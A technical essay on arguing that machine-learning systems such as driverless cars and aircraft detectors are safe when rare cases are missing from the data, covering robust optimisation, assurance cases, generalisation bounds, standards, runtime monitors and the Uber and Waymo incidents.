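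Varshney and Alemzadeh recommend leaving out features that have no causal relation to the outcome. A bird classifier that receives no information about the background has to give a duck the same label on land as on water, even if no training image shows a duck on land. The risk is leaving out a feature that matters only in rare conditions. For example, air temperature may have no visible effect on braking in data from a warm climate, but a model without temperature as an input could not adjust its predictions for ice.

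Varshney and Alemzadeh also recommend models that people can interpret. Someone can read what such a model will do in the unseen region, although this does not by itself correct the model. For example, a decision tree might contain the rule "if the speed is above 28, predict 52 metres", which an engineer can see is absurd at a speed of 50. A reader can still miss a rule that is wrong but plausible. Varshney and Alemzadeh exclude explanations produced afterwards for a complex model, because these are not the rules the model actually uses. They accept that both recommendations may lower accuracy on ordinary tests, but give no measurement of the loss.

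### Preparing for the worst of several distributions

Robust optimisation replaces the one unknown distribution with a set of possible ones and prepares for the worst of them. Varshney and Alemzadeh write $\theta$ for whatever is unknown, such as how common each class is or how many labels are wrong. $R(h,\theta)$ is the risk of function $h$ for a given $\theta$, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the lowest risk that someone who knew $\theta$ could achieve. The developer chooses the function that minimises one of

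$$\max_\theta\big(R(h,\theta)-R^*(\theta)\big)\qquad\text{or}\qquad\max_\theta\frac{R(h,\theta)}{R^*(\theta)} .$$

The difference, called regret, corresponds to a safety margin in engineering, such as the extra load a bridge could bear beyond its design load. The ratio corresponds to a safety factor.

Suppose a developer can make a car drive fast, moderately or slowly, and does not know whether customers will use it in a clear or a foggy region. The risks below are in invented units of harm. Slow driving carries some risk in clear weather because other cars overtake.

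| Driving style | Risk in clear region | Risk in foggy region | Worst risk | Worst regret | Worst ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 1 | 18 | 18 | 8 | 1.8 |
| Moderate | 4 | 13 | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Slow | 9 | 10 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

The lowest possible risk is 1 in the clear region and 10 in the foggy one. Minimising the worst risk leads to slow driving, because the comparison depends mainly on the risk in fog, even though that risk can't go below 10. Minimising regret leads to moderate driving, which is never more than 3 units above the lowest possible risk. Minimising the ratio to the lowest possible risk leads to fast driving, because a rise from 1 to 4 in the clear region is a fourfold increase. Each choice is reasonable by its own standard, so the developer has to decide which kind of loss matters.

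The result also depends on which distributions are in the set. If a snowy region is added where the three styles have risks of 60, 40 and 20, their worst regrets become 40, 20 and 8, so slow driving now has the smallest worst regret. The data don't determine whether snow belongs in the set. The developer also needs those three risks, which can't come from data without snow.

Sagawa and colleagues note that a very broad set of distributions can produce models optimised for implausible distributions at the expense of likely ones. Some broad sets still exclude the unseen region. A common choice is to include every distribution within a certain distance of the training data, measured using probability ratios. A distribution that includes any input absent from the training data can be infinitely far away by this measure, in which case the set contains only reweighted versions of the existing examples.

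Varshney and Alemzadeh describe a fairness constraint that has the same limit. It requires the risk of harm for a protected group to be at most 5/4 of the risk for everyone else, and a developer cannot check this without examples from both groups.

### Errors in other regions

One way to reach inputs with no examples is to state the required output for a whole region. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, trained networks to minimise

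$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(y_i,f(x_i))+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\max_{x\in D_j}L(z_j,f(x)).$$

The first part is the ordinary training loss. In the second, each $D_j$ is a region of possible inputs, $z_j$ is the required response there, and $\lambda$ sets how much the worst error in each region counts. A rule written by the developer replaces the missing examples.

The researchers applied this to a wheeled robot that follows a person and steers using 541 laser distance measurements. Under the rule, the robot must not drive forward when something is less than 20 centimetres ahead. They trained it with a method that calculates a guaranteed upper limit on the error throughout each region, then tested it in seven scenarios, such as following someone around a table or through a narrow hallway.

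| Inputs for which the rule forbids driving forward | Accuracy on new examples | Scenarios passed |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 84.7% | 7 of 7 |
| Three neighbouring beams below 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 76.8% | 5 of 7 |
| One beam below 20 cm, all others up to 3 m | 73.4% | 4 of 7 |
| One beam below 20 cm, all others up to 4 m | 53.2% | 0 of 7 |

The ordinary network passed every scenario, but Lechner and colleagues could construct laser readings that made it drive forward with a large object 10 centimetres away. The networks trained with the rule were immune to this but much worse at following people. With the two weaker versions of the rule, the failures happened only when the robot was driving forward, near the boundary of the forbidden regions. The networks seem to have satisfied the rule partly by making mistakes just outside the area where it applied.

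Lechner and colleagues also prove that the expected error outside the regions is at least as large as the error inside them. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the total training loss cannot fall below the safety threshold, so the experiment is the more important evidence. It used one robot and 2,705 training examples, and it shows that the error outside the regions can be large, but not that it always is.

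Results since then are mixed. The network that Li and colleagues trained to be unsure about outside images lost accuracy on altered versions of familiar images. The world model trained on crash videos generated routine driving about as realistically as Vista and GEM, or better, and its main drawback was some false collisions and needless braking. The crash videos show real events, while the robot's rule also covered combinations of laser readings that may never occur, which could explain part of the difference. Braking too early does little harm at low speed on a controlled route, but on a busy motorway it could cause the kind of collision that the training was meant to prevent.

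## Arguing that a system is safe when rare cases are missing

Extra data and built-in assumptions can shrink the unseen region, but a system in an open environment will still meet cases that its developers never recorded. Someone has to decide whether to deploy it anyway, and safety engineers usually justify that decision with an assurance case. *Safety*, a textbook chapter on products that use machine learning, describes this as a structured argument that breaks a safety claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each.

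### A typical assurance case

Suppose a company wants to show that its driverless car is safe around pedestrians. A simple assurance case might have four steps:

1. The car drives only in its operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the company intends it to operate. Here these are the mapped streets of one city, by day or night, without snow.
2. The training and test data cover this domain.
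3. The pedestrian detector has an error rate of 1 per cent on held-out data.
4. The detector will therefore make few errors in use, and the rest of the car will prevent most of them from causing harm.

The domain in step 1 lists only the conditions that someone thought of. Fog is not on the list, so a pedestrian in thick fog is inside the domain although nobody considered the case. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024) describes an incomplete specification of the operating conditions as one of the most common pitfalls in real applications. The report comes from a project that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss maker of neural-network flight software, finished in 2021.

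Step 2 is hard to check even for conditions on the list, because a developer has to check combinations of conditions as well as each condition separately. Cima and colleagues retell a story, probably folklore, about a tank detector that had only learned to tell the time of day. In a set of 1,000 photographs, half might be taken by day and half might show a tank. If every tank photograph was taken by day, the set would contain no tank at night and no empty field by day, even though each condition is balanced on its own.

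A colour image of 512 by 512 pixels consists of 786,432 numbers, so nobody can check every combination. Cima and colleagues suggest reducing each image to a few quantities, such as altitude, brightness and object size, and comparing their distribution in the data with the one expected in use. A mismatch proves that the data do not represent the domain, but a match is much weaker evidence that they do, because the images may differ in ways those quantities leave out. In a demonstration, one aircraft detector labelled a traffic cone as a helicopter. Its training images included a helicopter with a triangular rotor mast, and few developers would think to list traffic cones among the conditions for detecting aircraft.

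The error rate in step 3 is an average, so it can be low even when the system fails on rare cases. Developers add stress tests to look for these failures.

Step 4 often relies on errors being independent. If a detector misses an aircraft in 1 per cent of images, and each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing it in five successive images is one in ten billion. But a detector that does not recognise an unusual type of aircraft may miss it in every image. The chance of missing an aircraft completely is then at least as high as the chance of meeting one of that type, however many images the system combines.

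### Generalisation bounds as evidence

The two projects by EASA and Daedalean tried to give step 4 a mathematical basis. The first, whose report EASA published in 2020, used a landing guidance system as its example, and the second used a camera system that detects other aircraft. In slides on the first project, EASA calls a generalisation guarantee "a crucial characteristic" of the approach. Such a guarantee limits how much worse a model can do on new inputs than it did in development.

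The simplest version uses a held-out test set. If a model $h$ has an error rate of $\widehat R(h)$ on $n$ test examples, then with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ its true error rate satisfies

$$R(h)\ \le\ \widehat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With a million examples and 95 per cent confidence, the added term is about 0.0012, so a measured error rate of 1 per cent implies a true rate of at most 1.12 per cent. The bound holds for a model of any size, provided that the developer did not use the test set to choose it. If the developer tests 1,000 models and keeps the best, the bound has to allow for 1,000 chances of a lucky score, so $\ln(1/\delta)$ becomes $\ln(1000/\delta)$ and the added term rises to 0.0022. Cima and colleagues warn that developers must control such comparisons carefully.

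Other bounds use only the training error and the flexibility of the hypothesis class. A common measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. According to a 2025 lecture at the University of Washington, when a network has more parameters than training examples, the resulting bound on the error rate is far above 1, although no error rate can exceed 1. The VC dimension is also the same whether a network has fitted correct labels or random ones, so the bound cannot show that the network has learned anything and is much weaker evidence than the held-out bound.

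A bound on the average error rate is still weak evidence about rare cases. A case that turns up once in 100,000 inputs can change the error rate by at most 1 in 100,000, which is about 120 times smaller than the term the bound adds to the measured error rate. The developer would need about 15 billion test examples to shrink that term to the same size. A test with no errors supports the tighter bound of $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of test examples, but this is also a bound on the average.

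Like the $3/n$ bound, the guarantee holds only if the test resembles actual use. Suppose the tests contain no snow and snow makes up 5 per cent of driving in use. The model might fail every time it snows, so the error rate in use could be as high as

$$0.95\times0.0112+0.05\times1\approx0.061,$$

or 6.1 per cent instead of 1.12.

Finally, the test examples must be independent of one another. A million images from 1,000 flights are not, because images from the same flight share its weather, camera and landscape. In the extreme case where a model gets all the images from each flight right or all of them wrong, the developer has only 1,000 independent examples, and the added term rises to 0.039.

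Cima and colleagues state that the guarantee depends crucially on the developers having identified the operating conditions correctly, and on the data in development and in use both being independent samples from those conditions. The bound therefore supports step 3 and part of step 4, but it assumes steps 1 and 2.

### Standards and regulations

Several standards for road vehicles address conditions that nobody has listed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing in the system has broken but its design cannot cope with the situation. It sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A developer can reduce the risk from known hazards by changing the design or restricting the conditions in which the system operates. The developer also has to search for unknown hazards with varied tests and driving, and then argue that the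 remaining risk is acceptable.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A developer who follows it derives data requirements from the vehicle's safety requirements, then checks the data against them. UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, requires an assurance case for vehicles that drive without human supervision. It lists topics the case has to cover, such as what the vehicle does when it leaves the conditions it was designed for, but doesn't set a required number of test miles. It also requires the company to keep looking for evidence against its own argument after the vehicle enters service. Both standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

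Binding rules for AI in aviation are still being developed. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. AVweb reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that the public comment period had closed in March and that EASA had yet to respond to the comments. The proposal covers systems that assist people or cooperate with them, and a planned second proposal would adapt the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also extended its guidance, published as a concept paper, to advanced automation and reinforcement learning.

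Agreed methods for meeting such requirements are harder to find. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* notes that more research was needed to identify workable ways of showing compliance. Three organisations, including Airbus Protect and the French testing laboratory LNE, worked on this for two years. EASA lists representative data and guarantees of generalisation among their main subjects.

Standards can require a developer to search for unknown hazards, but they cannot ensure that the search succeeds, so a developer can comply fully and still miss a hazard such as fog. *Safety* likewise says that no technique for hazard analysis, the systematic listing of what could go wrong, guarantees a complete list.

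### An estimate for each situation

A developer can at least show how strong the evidence is in each situation on the list. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keep a separate record for each. If a detector has succeeded $r$ times and failed $s$ times in a situation, they estimate its success rate and their uncertainty as

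$$\text{estimate}=\frac{r+2a}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

This amounts to adding two imaginary trials to the record. The base rate $a$ is the share of these imaginary trials that succeed, and Herd and colleagues normally set it to one half. The uncertainty $u$ is 1 before any real trials and approaches zero as they accumulate.

They applied this to a standard object detector on photographs of American roads. The table shows the results for people.

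| Situation | Found | Missed | Estimated success rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All photographs together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

These rates count every labelled person in single photographs, including distant and half-hidden ones, so they don't measure how often the detector makes a dangerous miss. The 22 people in fog make up less than 0.1 per cent of the total, so missing all of them would have changed the overall figure by no more than 0.02 percentage points. Herd and colleagues suggest more testing in fog or excluding it from the domain, but the 22 examples already indicate a serious weakness. The detector found only five of them, which would be unlikely if its true success rate in fog were above about 45 per cent and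 the examples were independent. They may not be independent, because several people may have come from the same photograph.

A truck on a foggy night appeared only once, and the detector missed it. A plain success rate would be 0 per cent, but a single trial is too little evidence for such a definite figure. The formula gives an estimate of 33.3 per cent with an uncertainty of 0.667, so most of the estimate comes from the base rate.

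If the truck had never appeared, the uncertainty would have been 1 and the estimate would have been 50 per cent, which is just the base rate that the developer chose. A base rate of 0.9 would have given 90 per cent. Even with the 22 people in fog, changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the estimate from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent. In clear daylight, the same change raises it by 0.04 percentage points. A reader can at least tell from a high uncertainty that an estimate is mostly an assumption.

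Defining situations more narrowly gives a more accurate record but leaves fewer examples in each. Ten conditions with four possible values each produce 1,048,576 situations, so a million test examples would average fewer than one per situation. Broader situations can hide a weakness, such as poor performance on people in dark clothing at night. The method also assumes that the failure rate within a situation stays constant, and it gives old results the same weight as new ones even if the model has changed.

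A more basic limit, which Herd and colleagues acknowledge, is that their overall estimate assumes the list of situations is complete. It is therefore "blind to scenarios that have never been encountered or conceived." The estimate omits any situation missing from the list, whereas it includes a listed situation with no examples and gives it an uncertainty of 1.

### A monitor and a fallback

An assurance case does not have to depend on the learned component being right. *Safety* illustrates this with an example from the safety engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a gas tank less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it will burst at a higher pressure and the explosion will be worse. A valve that releases gas at high pressure can make a tank with thinner walls safer.

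Runtime assurance applies this idea to software. A monitor checks each action that a learned component proposes, and if the action fails the check, a simpler fallback controller takes over. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, but not the learned component. A handbook from the European standards body for space projects gives guidelines for a similar arrangement called a safety cage (ECSS, 2024).

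Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a system is safe whatever the learned component proposes. Their guarantee rests on three conditions:

- **No bypass.** The component can reach the controls only through the monitor. A monitor that skips its check when the component reports high confidence breaks this condition, and networks can be highly confident far from their data.
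- **A sound set of actions.** Before each decision, the monitor produces a set of approved actions. The guarantee limits the probability that the set contains any unsafe action.
- **A certified fallback.** Engineers have shown in advance that the fallback keeps the system safe from every state in which it may have to take over.

The second condition is stricter than checking each action separately. Suppose a monitor approves 5 per cent of unsafe actions, and a planner keeps proposing actions until one passes. If all the proposals are unsafe and the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one of ten passes is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40 per cent. With 50 proposals, it is about 92 per cent. This does not require a malicious planner, because planning software normally tries again after a rejection.

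Under the three conditions, Wan and colleagues prove that

$$\Pr(\text{safety violation})\ \le\ \Gamma+\sum_t\varepsilon_t+\eta .$$

The monitor uses a set of states the system might be in. $\Gamma$ is the probability that the true state is ever outside this set, $\varepsilon_t$ is the probability that the check goes wrong at step $t$, and $\eta$ is the probability that the advance proof about the fallback fails. If the check correctly follows a fixed rule, every $\varepsilon_t$ is zero. The learned component does not appear in the bound, so a developer can retrain or replace it without a new safety argument.

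Rare cases still affect the other two terms, $\Gamma$ and $\eta$. If the monitor relies on a learned detector to tell whether the road is clear, and the detector misses a pedestrian in fog, the true state falls outside the monitor's set. $\Gamma$ then includes the same unknown failure rate that the monitor was supposed to make harmless. A monitor that brakes for any solid object within stopping distance depends less on training data, because it does not have to recognise the object. $\eta$ is small only if the engineers' assumptions hold in the rare case, and a fallback certified for dry roads may fail on ice.

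A second theorem shows what poor visibility costs. Suppose that driving on is safe if the road is empty but not if a child is standing on it. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the monitor approves driving on when the child is there, and $\beta$ the probability that it refuses when the road is empty. Let $\delta$ measure how much the sensor readings differ between the two situations, from 0 for identical readings to 1 for readings that never overlap. Then

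$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ \ge\ 1 .$$

If thick fog reduces $\delta$ to 0.1 and the developer allows wrong approvals at most 1 per cent of the time, any monitor using the same readings must refuse on at least 89 per cent of empty roads.

The car can still drive if it chooses an action that is safe in both situations. With the brakes from the earlier example and 20 metres of visibility, it can stop for a child at the edge of its view from just under 18 metres per second, or from a lower speed once reaction time is included. This works only if someone has made the car limit its speed according to visibility. Wan and colleagues offer only theory, with no test on a vehicle. They also do not say how to calculate which actions are safe, which may be the hardest part for a car driving among people.

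### Two failures on the road

A test car running Uber's driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour, so she was then some 110 metres away. The brakes from the earlier example would have stopped the car in 24 metres.

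The software classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It made no allowance for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then delayed its response by one second. Uber's engineers had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. They had also set up the car's factory-fitted emergency braking so that it was off whenever their own software was driving. The human operator was looking at her phone. The board named this as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors.

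More training images of people pushing bicycles might have made the classification steadier. But missing data cannot be the main explanation, because the software had detected an object in good time. People often cross roads away from crossings, and Uber was deliberately testing on a public road at night, so any reasonable operating domain would have included both the person and the conditions. The larger faults were in the design. A monitor that braked for any object moving into the car's path would not have had to classify it as a bicycle. The operator was supposed to be the fallback, but nobody had made sure that she could do that.

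In a less serious case involving more unusual objects, Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 driverless cars in May 2025 because the cars might hit chains, gates and similar barriers. According to its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, there were 16 such collisions between 2022 and 2024, none of which injured anyone. Waymo had already updated the software before the recall.

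Gates and chains are ordinary parts of a city, so the stated domain included them even if nobody had listed them. It is less clear whether the data or the design was at fault. The sensors may have missed chains because they are thin, training examples may have been scarce, or the planner may have treated a detected chain as something it could drive through. The collisions caused no injuries, so they don't add to the injury rates that Waymo compares with those of human drivers, but sorting the fleet's crashes by type could reveal the weakness.

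### Evidence for every situation or for the whole fleet

Engineers disagree about how much a good overall safety record should count. Some would accept a driverless car if the fleet as a whole causes clearly less harm than human drivers, as Waymo's mileage suggests its fleet does. Others want evidence of safety in each situation the developer has identified, including the uncommon ones. Philip Koopman, the engineer who led the drafting of UL 4600, has argued that lower average harm is not enough if the remaining risk falls more heavily on a vulnerable group, such as pedestrians.

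As an invented example, suppose human drivers cause 10.9 deaths per billion miles, of which 0.1 occur in fog, and driverless cars cause 3, of which 1 occurs in fog. The driverless cars cause 72 per cent fewer deaths overall but ten times as many in fog. Someone who looks at the average would allow them everywhere, because they would save 7.9 lives per billion miles, while someone who looks at each situation would object to their use in fog. If people drove in fog and the cars drove the rest of the time, there would be 2.1 deaths per billion miles, fewer than with either kind of driver alone.

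That solution requires knowing the figure for fog, and Waymo's 270 million miles are too few to measure a rate of one death per billion miles. The evidence has to come from near misses, closed tracks or simulation, and each needs an argument connecting it to real deaths. Herd and colleagues consider it infeasible to gather complete statistical evidence for a whole driving system. They note that in practice companies combine figures for selected components with qualitative reasoning about the rest.

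Unlike a list of situations, fleet statistics count every recorded crash, including kinds that nobody foresaw. They also limit demands for more evidence. A regulator who required proof for each of a million situations might never approve any car, and in the example people would keep dying at more than three times the rate. But the statistics are available only after the cars have been on the road, and they are of little use for predicting safety in a new city or after a major software change.

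No one can determine from data how much risk is acceptable. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that the public tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aviation, so "better than human drivers" is a much weaker standard than the one airlines must meet.

*Safety* recommends combining evidence from the field with evidence of careful engineering, such as hazard analysis and safeguards for each hazard found. This seems right for hazards that the analysis has identified or that have already occurred, since each kind of evidence can expose gaps in the other. But neither kind covers a hazard that nobody has identified and no car has encountered. For such a hazard, a developer can cite only safeguards that work without recognising it, such as driving slowly enough to stop for anything solid, and must defend the assumption that they will work when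 it appears.
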